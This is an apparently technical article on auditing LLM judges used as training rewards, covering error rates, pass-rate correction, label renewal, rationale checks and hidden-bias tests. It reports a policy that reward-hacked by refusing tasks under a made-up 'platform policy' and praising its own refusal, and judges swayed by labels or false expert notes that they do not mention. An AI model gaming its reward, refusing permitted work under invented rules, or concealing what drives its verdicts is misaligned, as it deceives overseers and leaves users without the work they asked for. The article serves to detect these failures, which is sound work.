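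The top judges also made mostly different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. This low overlap helps when combining several judges, but the errors aren't independent. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, two judges with independent errors, each wrong 8% of the time, would overlap by only about 4%.

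### Batching, voting and stricter prompts

Peng and colleagues also tested changes to the judging procedure, using six judges and a fifth of the benchmark.

Putting several criteria into one call had small, mixed effects on judges' accuracy on research reports. On coding transcripts, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. A fifth of the coding cases contains only about 29 unmet criteria, spread over four types, so one changed verdict can move a judge's overall score by nearly 2 points. But the losses are far larger than that, and they suggest that separate calls matter most when the judge has a long transcript to search.

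Majority voting, in which the same judge grades a response several times and the most common verdict is used, helped a little. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. With five votes, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.3 points on coding transcripts, while no judge gained more than 1.1 on research reports.

Majority voting reduces a judge's random errors, but it makes the judge wrong more often on criteria it usually gets wrong. If a judge is right about a criterion 80% of the time, a majority of three votes is right 90% of the time, but if it's right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

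Telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence had opposite effects on different models. On coding transcripts, this instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A developer who wants to fix a lenient judge this way should first run the new prompt on the labelled set.

### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often report the *pass rate*, the share of criteria that the judge marks as met. This mixes deserved and undeserved credit:

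**observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the invented sample, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.80 and an observed pass rate of 0.60. The true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.40 ÷ 0.75 = 0.533. The observed rate is therefore almost 7 percentage points too high.

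The denominator is called Youden's J. It equals Gupta and Joshi's 1 − *a* − *b*, so it also measures how much random errors weaken the training signal. When J is close to zero, dividing by it makes the corrected result unusable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the judge must at least do better than chance.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for published results, along with a confidence interval that reflects the limited number of human labels. The paper tests the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

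Someone with 384 human labels could also ignore the judge and count how many of the labelled criteria are met. By Lee and colleagues' formula, with a random sample, counting would give the true rate in the example to within 5.0 points. Using the same labels to correct a very large number of judge verdicts would give it to within 4.2 points, a small improvement. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for correction to be more precise than counting. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

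*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each of 65,704 pairs, drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper, were similar. Against human labels on 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The correction assumes that these two rates hold for all 65,704 pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

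### Renewing the labels during training

Training can break that assumption. Suppose the policy learns phrases that lead the judge to credit unmet criteria, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while its sensitivity and the true rate stay the same.

| | Early in training | Later, with the old labels | Later, with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
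| Specificity used in the correction | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.533 | 0.658 | 0.533 |

The observed rate rises by 9 points although the responses are no better. Correcting it with the old labels inflates the false gain to more than 12 points, because the correction divides by 0.75. Only with new labels can we see that nothing has improved. The judge is now so inaccurate that simply counting the results in 384 new labels gives a better estimate (within 5.0 points) than using those labels to correct the observed rate (within 6.7).

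Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two different models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

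An early and a late version of a policy are also two different models, so each needs its own labels. When both have them, Fiedler generally prefers another estimator, PPI++. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all responses and its pass rate on the labelled ones. When the judge is poor, the multiple shrinks towards zero, so the estimate stays close to the human average. In the biology comparison, PPI++ did correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

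Fiedler also asks researchers to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals, and to say whether the compared models shared one set of labels. For a training run, that means giving these figures for each stage.

According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's own account, people at Netflix regrade about 300 of the judged texts each week and recalibrate the judge if its verdicts have drifted. The judge checks short explanations of film recommendations and isn't a training reward, but the example gives a sense of how large a regular check can be. A random sample of 300 estimates a 10% error rate to within 3.4 percentage points.

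Old labels are still useful for checking the judge itself. If the developer changes the judge's prompt or version, running the new judge on the old labeled responses shows how the change affected its verdicts, because the responses are the same.

### Human labels or a stronger judge

Human labels are expensive. Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case. At that pace, and at the $49 an hour that Peng and colleagues use as a reference, labelling 384 cases would take 78 hours and cost about $3,800 each time the auditor renews the set. A stronger model can label thousands of cases for much less, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three this way. RuVerBench suggests that the best models are accurate enough on ordinary responses, but a policy's responses don't stay ordinary during training.

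Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can fail in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold standard" and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its ratings from 0 to 9. Some judges gave only a rating, while others were trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and reasoned before rating. The researchers then used these judges to train three small policies and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

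Most policies trained with judges that gave only a rating ended up with almost perfect rewards, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, eventually fell, which is a sign of ordinary reward hacking.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B also rose, even though one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the tasks. Anyone using GPT-OSS-120B as the standard would have called the training a success. The researchers found the problem by reading the policy's output. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy.

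Liu and colleagues had already put safeguards against such tricks into the judge's prompt. They added more after seeing these outputs, but the tricks still fooled GPT-OSS-120B. The tricks also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard, where this policy beat the comparison model in about 90% of creative-writing tasks.

The judges' accuracy before training did not predict whether their policies would fool GPT-OSS-120B. On a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 against GPT-OSS-120B. A version trained without GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning scored 85.1, but its policies did not fool GPT-OSS-120B. The first judge probably picked up GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses by copying its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit both.

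These judges gave one overall rating, and they might have been harder to fool if they had given separate verdicts on specific criteria. For instance, a refusal would fail a criterion that requires identifying the cause of a patient's symptoms. But giving the rating-only judge a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't prevent reward hacking. Both of the misled stronger judges also came from OpenAI, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model from another company would have noticed.

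It also matters when the human labels are collected. Scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000 of a 1,200-step run, then rose sharply. People labeling responses only from the first half could easily have missed the change. Someone reading a few top-scoring responses late in training would have spotted it in minutes.

A panel is safer than a single strong judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Even a large panel may do worse than a little human labelling. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that correcting judges' biases with five human-labelled datasets cut the largest error in estimated quality to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination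 of 14 models.

A stronger judge or a panel should label a large sample, and people should label a smaller part of it at each stage of training. The human labels show whether the stronger judge is still accurate enough to serve as the standard. The stronger judge should come from a different model family than the training judge and should not have been used to train it.

### Google's three steps

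In October 2026, Google published its own method for auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises. It's meant for companies that use judges to evaluate AI products, but its three steps correspond closely to checks on a training reward:

| Google's step | Corresponding check on a reward | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same output several times and measure the variation | Repeated grading of a random sample | Those the judge makes every time |
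| Compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure | Blind labels, kappa and balanced accuracy | Those that appear later in training |
| Use separate judges for separate criteria, and at least two models on the same output | One criterion per call, and a reference panel | Those the models share |

Large swings in repeated scores could mean that the rubric is too ambiguous, as Google suggests, or that the judge is weak. Human labels help to distinguish the two. If people agree on a criterion but the judge's scores still vary, the wording probably isn't the problem.

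Google also recommends checking agreement between models to detect deterioration without immediate human review. Disagreement is useful for this and shows the auditor which items to label next. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 gave high scores to the policy that refused to write essays.

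## Checking whether the judge's reasoning supports its verdict

Human labels show how often the judge is wrong, but people can label only a few hundred verdicts at a time. A second language model can check thousands of the judge's logged rationales. The auditor asks this model whether the rationale supports the verdict (the consistency check), whether the response contains the content cited in the rationale (the quotation check), and whether the rationale covers every part of the criterion (the coverage check).

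### The three checks

For each entry in the sample, the second model receives the response, the criterion, the judge's rationale and the verdict. It then works through three steps:

1. Consistency: assume that everything the rationale claims about the response is true, and decide whether that would justify the verdict under the criterion as written.
2. Quotation: split the rationale into separate claims about the response, and copy out the passage that supports each one. A program confirms that the passage occurs in the response, and the second model decides whether it supports the claim.
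3. Coverage: split the criterion into its required parts, and find the claim that addresses each part.

Without the assumption in the first step, the second model may grade the response again, which gives the auditor another judge's opinion instead of a check on the first judge's reasoning.

Here are two invented log entries for criterion B in the medical example. In both cases the response contains "See a doctor within 48 hours, without fail" and gives no reason.

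```json
{
  "criterion": "B: gives a time limit for seeing a doctor and a reason",
  "rationale": "The response says to see a doctor within 48 hours.",
  "verdict": true
}
{
  "criterion": "B: gives a time limit for seeing a doctor and a reason",
  "rationale": "The response says to see a doctor within 48 hours because the symptoms could quickly get worse.",
  "verdict": true
}
```

| Check | First entry: time limit only | Second entry: invented reason |
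|---|---|---|
| Consistency | fails, because a time limit alone does not meet B | passes, because a time limit and a reason would meet B |
| Quotation | passes, with the sentence about 48 hours | fails, because no passage gives a reason |
| Coverage | fails, because no claim concerns a reason | passes, because the claims address both parts |

The second entry is the more dangerous one. It reads like a careful judgment, and only the demand for a quotation exposes it.

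The second model might still offer the 48-hour sentence as evidence for the invented reason. The program would accept the sentence because it is genuine, so the result would depend on whether the second model detects that the sentence gives no reason. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether quotations from clinical guidelines support medical claims, has useful instructions for this step. The model must use only the quotation as evidence. If the quotation doesn't fully support the claim, the model classifies the claim as either overstating a point in the quotation or adding a point that the quotation doesn't contain, as in the second entry. When the case is unclear, the model gives less credit.

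The consistency and coverage checks find the same fault in the first entry, but they give different results when a rationale just asserts its conclusion. "The response meets both requirements" passes the consistency check because it would justify "met" if it were true, but it fails the coverage check because it contains no specific claim about the time limit or the reason.

Checking a "not met" verdict is harder because missing content can't be quoted. The rationale needs to address only the part of the criterion that the response fails, but the second model has to search the whole response for a passage that would satisfy that part. Criteria that apply throughout a response need a similar search. Peng and colleagues describe a criterion that required a coding agent to combine similar tests into one test with several inputs. GPT-5.4 credited the agent for combining some of them and overlooked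 the repetitive tests that remained. The judge could have supported that verdict with a genuine quotation, so finding the mistake requires looking for counterexamples in the rest of the response.

The program that looks for quotations should also accept partial matches. The second model may copy the right sentence but change its formatting or drop a word, and an exact text search would then report a genuine quotation as missing. But a partial match can also accept a quotation that has lost a "not", so the second model should be given the passage as it appears in the response.

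A developer can make some of these checks practical to run on every verdict by asking the judge for a quotation for each part of the criterion. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system with rules of this kind. Its program accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge has assessed at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the judge must also mark the evidence as covering what the claim asserts. These rules catch a judge that contradicts itself but not one that misreads a passage, because the program relies on the judge's own assessment.

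A verdict may be right even if its rationale fails a check. For example, if the response in the first entry explained the urgency in a later paragraph, "met" would be correct and only the rationale would be incomplete. The auditor should therefore send failed entries to the blind labellers and count them as judge errors only if the labels show that the verdict was wrong.

### Validating the second model

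The second model also makes mistakes, and how many depends heavily on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judge models rated explanations of denied requests. An explanation was good if changing the facts it named would get the request approved. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings had only a 56% to 62% chance of ranking a good explanation above a bad one, compared with 50% for guessing. One judge, Luna, reached about 97% when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would reverse the decision.

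"Is this rationale correct?" is therefore a poor audit question, and "Which sentence of the response gives a reason?" is a much better one. Asking each question in a separate call is also safer, because Luna's ratings of overall quality changed noticeably when it no longer answered the other questions first.

The auditor then needs people to answer the same questions for a sample of entries, without seeing the second model's answers. When Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) built *TenetBench*, a test of whether language models follow Russian professional codes of ethics, they hid their judge's verdicts from the specialists who checked it, because people who see a model's answer tend to approve it. They also finalized the judge's design before collecting any human labels, so they couldn't adjust it to match the labels.

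In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) validated their second model, Gemini-3-Pro, on 53 rationales. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was an encouraging 0.90, but all the rationales came from one judge, Qwen3-14B. In *PRIMEAPE*, a small automatic checker read rationales and identified the verdict each expressed. It agreed with human readers on 95% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's rationales but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's. These figures are rough, with only 24 to 39 rationales per judge, but the difference is large enough that an auditor should validate the second model on rationales from the judge under audit.

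Another method is to plant faults and count how many the second model finds. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, did this with 2,000 judgments that compared two responses. They invented evidence in some copies, deleted important points in others, and reversed the verdict in others while leaving the rationale alone. Then they calculated three scores that roughly match the quotation, coverage and consistency checks:

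| Planted fault | Soundness (≈ quotation) | Coverage | Decision support (≈ consistency) | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Missing key points | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Reversed verdict | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

No single check finds all three faults. Missing points were the hardest to detect, even with the combined score. The test counted a fault as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05 from that of the original judgment. This made it easier than a real audit, where the auditor has no fault-free original to compare with.

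Sun and colleagues also made harmless changes. Adding true but irrelevant details lowered the combined score in 20.5% of cases, and adding a real advantage of the losing response lowered it in 16.5%. When few rationales are faulty, false alarms at this rate would outnumber the real faults an audit finds. If 50 of 1,000 rationales are faulty and the second model flags 90% of those but also 20% of the sound ones, it flags 45 faulty rationales and 190 sound ones, so about four out of five flags are false. The auditor can still estimate the true share of faulty rationales with the correction for pass rates, using the second model's own error rates: (0.235 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.05. But someone has to read the flagged rationales to find out which ones are faulty.

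### Wrong verdicts with consistent rationales

Many audits check only consistency, because that check needs no outside standard. *PRIMEAPE*, published in November 2026, shows how little we can learn from a consistent rationale. It contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve judge models then did the same task.

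The researchers studied 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, about half of them from wrong verdicts. Annotators read each rationale without seeing the instruction or the responses, and decided which verdict it expressed. When the judge was wrong, they inferred its verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct verdict from 2%, and most of the rest were unclear. When the judge was right, they inferred its verdict from 85%.

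Wrong verdicts therefore passed the consistency check slightly more often than right ones. If 20% of a judge's verdicts are wrong and an auditor keeps only the verdicts with consistent rationales, then at these rates 20.4% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong, so the check would not have reduced the share of wrong verdicts. A finding that 87% of rationales support their verdicts is almost no evidence about whether the rewards are right, and even less if the judge writes its rationale after the verdict.

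This is partly because many rationales state the preference outright, as in "Response B is better because...". The researchers removed every sentence containing words such as "better" or "equally" and ran their automatic checker on the rest. For rationales that supported wrong verdicts, the checker still recovered the wrong verdict 59% of the time and the right one 22.5% of the time.

Rubric criteria give a consistency check more specific requirements to compare a rationale against. *PRIMEAPE* counts a verdict as wrong when it differs from a single annotator's preference, and which of two texts sounds more natural is partly a matter of taste. Criterion B has two explicit parts, so a check can detect when a rationale leaves one out, as in the first log entry. But it will miss errors like the one in the second entry, where the rationale includes an invented reason.

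Comparing the judge's reasons with human ones was more informative. By an automatic measure, the judge's reasons covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning when its verdict was correct and 21% to 23% when it was wrong. The researchers didn't validate this measure against human judgment, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Asking another model whether it agrees with the verdict is a poor substitute for human reasons. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all chose a verdict that the annotators had rejected. A second model with the same mistaken preference will probably approve the judge's rationale too, but it will still have trouble quoting a supporting sentence if the response doesn't contain one.

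*PRIMEAPE* also complicates the earlier advice to judge criteria separately and keep a rationale. Agreement with people fell for all twelve judges, by an average of 3.0 points, when they wrote the rationale for each criterion in a separate call instead of writing them all in one call. The criteria were broad qualities of paired responses, unlike the specific criteria in a rubric, but the result is another reason to compare formats on labelled data before training.

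### Training judges to match human reasons

A judge's training can make its reasons worse. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a judge of mathematical proofs, if rewarded only for matching experts' scores, can earn full reward on a flawed proof while naming faults that don't exist. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score, and included its feedback in the judge's reward. Three methods from 2026 apply similar checks when training judges to choose between two open-ended responses.

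*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) compares the judge's reasons with those of human experts. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations. A language model splits each explanation into separate points and drops vague ones such as "Response B is better". The judge lists its own reasons, and another model matches the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human reasons that the judge's list recovers. Despite its name, it measures agreement with people and doesn't test whether a rationale supports its own verdict.

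In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. People preferred response B for four reasons, including that response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose B, but o3 gave three of the four human reasons and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which read "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained with o3-mini's verdicts could learn to write that heading and ignore the limit. Even the best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested identified only about 40% of the human reasons.

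They then used GRPO to train judges with this reward:

**reward = average precision of the reasons × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not)**

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The fraction of the judge's reasons that have matched so far is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or 0.16.

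The multiplication is necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, the combined reward raised the average score on two tests of judges, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to nearly zero with the combined reward.

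The policy trained with the better judge also scored higher on Arena-Hard. On the creative-writing part, it scored 69.1%, against 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On the hard-prompt part, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The main drawback of this method is that it needs detailed human reasons for every training example. Rationale consistency also improved much less on unfamiliar material, rising from 23.9% to 25.3% on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons.

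### Training with reference judgments

R-Align, Lai and colleagues' method, replaces most of the human reasons with reference judgments written by Gemini-3-Pro. Where a dataset contains only the preferred response, Gemini-3-Pro explains why that response is better. For HelpSteer3, it combines several people's comments into one explanation. A second model then picks out the decisive points in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale identifies them. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict is correct and its rationale passes this check, and 0 otherwise.

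The same check shows how often a correct verdict rests on poor reasons. These are results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with poor reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
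| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% |

These judges are almost equally accurate, but the quality of their reasons varies greatly. Gemini-3-Pro's figure is biased in its favor because the same model wrote the references and checked the rationales. A rationale is rated "poor" if it misses the decisive points in the reference, so a judge with a different but valid reason would fail. Lai and colleagues think this is rare, since strong reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro also have low rates of poor rationales.

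The difference seems to matter for training. Lai and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The first policy improved on outside benchmarks, but the second collapsed, although RRM-32B was slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3. The judges may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the poor reasons caused the collapse.

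Comparing the trained judges gives better evidence, because they differ only in the reward used to train them. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, against 59.4 with the verdict-only judge. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. The gains were uneven, and the policy trained with the smaller R-Align judge was worse at following precise instructions (26.9 against 30.3 on IFBench).

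Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used to train policies, average policy performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of a judge's HelpSteer3 verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned, but at only 0.37 with accuracy alone. They used only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Gemini-3-Pro was too expensive to check every rationale during training, so GPT-OSS-120B did it, with F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.91 against Gemini-3-Pro's decisions. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave poor reasons for more than a third of its own correct verdicts. Comparing a rationale with a good reference is apparently much easier than finding the decisive reason unaided. An auditor who can get reference explanations for a few hundred responses may therefore be able to use a cheaper second model to check the judge's rationales.

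### Training without reference reasons

DECERT, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, needs neither human reasons nor reference judgments, only the correct verdict for each training example. It uses the three scores from their planted-fault test:

- Soundness measures whether the response supports each claim and whether the conclusions follow. One unsupported claim lowers the score of everything that depends on it.
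- Coverage measures how many important differences between the responses the rationale addresses. A separate model lists these differences without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict, and it counts every criterion the rationale leaves open against that verdict.

For general questions, the four criteria are correctness (weight 0.30), instruction-following (0.30), completeness (0.25) and clarity (0.15). If a rationale establishes that response A is better on the first two and omits the others, the margin for A is the 0.60 weight of the first two minus the 0.40 weight of the others, or 0.20. The decision support score rescales this margin to between 0 and 1, giving (1 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.60. The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

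Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each comparison and ranked them by:

**total = (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not, + 0.5 × quality) ÷ 1.5**

A correct verdict always outranks a wrong one. If only some of the eight verdicts are correct, the judge learns to prefer the highest-ranked judgment to the lowest. If all eight are correct, it learns from the best and worst rationales, but only if their quality differs by more than 0.25.

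One such pair came from a question about how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 billion kilometres. Response A gave the right answer, 6.62 hours, and response B gave about five minutes. Both rationales ended in a verdict for A, but one described the five-minute answer as factually correct and based its verdict mostly on A's presentation. Both scored 1.00 for decision support, but the rationale with the factual error scored 0.23 for soundness, compared with 0.94 for the other.

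The training set had about 10,000 example judgments and 8,000 pairs from HelpSteer3. Both verdicts were correct in roughly 3,000 of the pairs. Compared with training on verdicts alone, DECERT raised RM-Bench scores from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B. The share of stated reasons that didn't support the conclusions drawn from them fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. When the researchers changed an important point in a response, Llama's rationales reflected the change 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training.

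The weakest part is the list of important differences. GPT-4o-mini, which compiled the list, found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had identified in 500 examples, and the more expensive GPT-4o did no better. A rationale can therefore get full marks for coverage while missing most of what a person would consider important. This is less of a problem for a rubric with explicit criteria, because the auditor can take the required parts from each criterion.

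Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with their judges, so we don't know whether the better rationales lead to better rewards. They also acknowledge that a well-supported rationale may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. For instance, a judge could favour a response for its length and then write a rationale that passes all three checks without mentioning length.

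## Testing for influences the judge does not mention

A judge that prefers long responses can quote a real strength of the longer response and a real weakness of the shorter one. Its rationale would then pass the consistency, quotation and coverage checks without mentioning length.

An auditor can find influences the judge does not mention by changing one feature that should not matter, keeping everything else the same, and having the judge grade each response again. If verdicts change more often than they do when the judge grades an identical text twice, the feature affects the verdict. The auditor then checks whether the judge's rationale mentions the feature.

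### Verdict shifts and acknowledgment

The experiment gives two rates. The changed feature is called a *cue*.

**verdict shift rate = verdicts that change with the cue ÷ verdicts tested**

**cue acknowledgment rate = rationales that mention the cue ÷ rationales written**

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories to measure both. For example, they told the judge that response 1 was written in 2025 and response 2 in 1950, then swapped these invented labels without changing the texts.

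On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950. Neither GPT-4o nor the other judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, mentioned a label in any rationale under any condition. They explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness.

This published figure is a net shift, which can be smaller than the share of verdicts that changed. If 35 of 100 verdicts moved towards the newer label and 5 moved away from it, the net shift would be 30 points, but 40 verdicts would have changed. The net shift could even be zero when many verdicts changed, if equal numbers moved in each direction, so an auditor should report both the net shift and the share of verdicts that changed.

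Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each condition again had 100 pairs. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Label | Texts | Net shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | date | factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | date | stories | 71 | 0% |
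| Gemma-3-27B | date | factual | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | date | factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | education | stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | ethnicity | factual | 3 | 46% |

Shifts were larger on stories than on factual answers (an average of 23 points versus 18), and judges mentioned the labels less often on stories (2% versus 10%). Gender labels had little effect on any judge.

Whether a judge mentioned a label was largely unrelated to whether the label influenced it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales, yet its verdicts still shifted by 32 points. It also mentioned ethnicity often, but ethnicity had almost no net effect on its verdicts. An auditor who searched the rationales for suspicious words would have flagged the ethnicity label and missed Claude 3 Haiku's large preference for recent stories.

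The acknowledgment rates cover all rationales, so we don't know how often Qwen3-235B mentioned the date when the date changed its verdict. An auditor should calculate the rate for changed verdicts separately. The judges also had to give their choice first and then a brief reason. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might mention such influences more often.

The date of a factual answer may be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date. That would justify some of the shift on factual questions, but not the judge's failure to mention the date, and it does little to justify the shifts on stories.

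### Newer judges

Those judges are old now. The closest test on 2026 models is *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), which studied judges that can run code and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Each judge graded each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then graded it three more times with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their originally correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

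Sometimes the judge stated the influence openly. In one case, Claude confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, but failed the work anyway and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In another, the judge confirmed that a text-editing script produced exactly the right output. It then guessed at what the reviewer had probably objected to and took off points because two of the script's three macros were trivial, which the task did not forbid. The closing explanation, as printed, gives the trivial macros as the reason and doesn't mention the reviewer, so an auditor would need the judge's intermediate reasoning to see the connection.

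The main results don't include an acknowledgment rate, so we can't say whether newer judges are generally more open about their influences than older ones. The note was also a much stronger cue than a date, because it told the judge what the verdict should be. Some deference to an expert is reasonable, but these judges had usually gathered the evidence that the expert was wrong. In about 70% of the harmful changes made by the two Claude models, the judge had reached the right conclusion before reversing it.

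A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. A judge used for rewards usually doesn't need to see earlier verdicts, so it's simpler to leave them out of its prompt.

### Collecting the evidence before the score

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used a causal design to separate the effect of labels from that of the text. Their judges compared two summaries of a document under five conditions:

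- no labels
- labels saying that a language model wrote summary 1 and older software wrote summary 2
- the same labels swapped
- an official-looking but meaningless badge
- swapped labels, which the researchers corrected after the first verdict

Because the summaries stay the same, any systematic difference from the first condition must come from the labels. In the main experiments, one model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs and found neither summary clearly better in 94 and 92 of them, respectively, so "tie" was usually the right answer.

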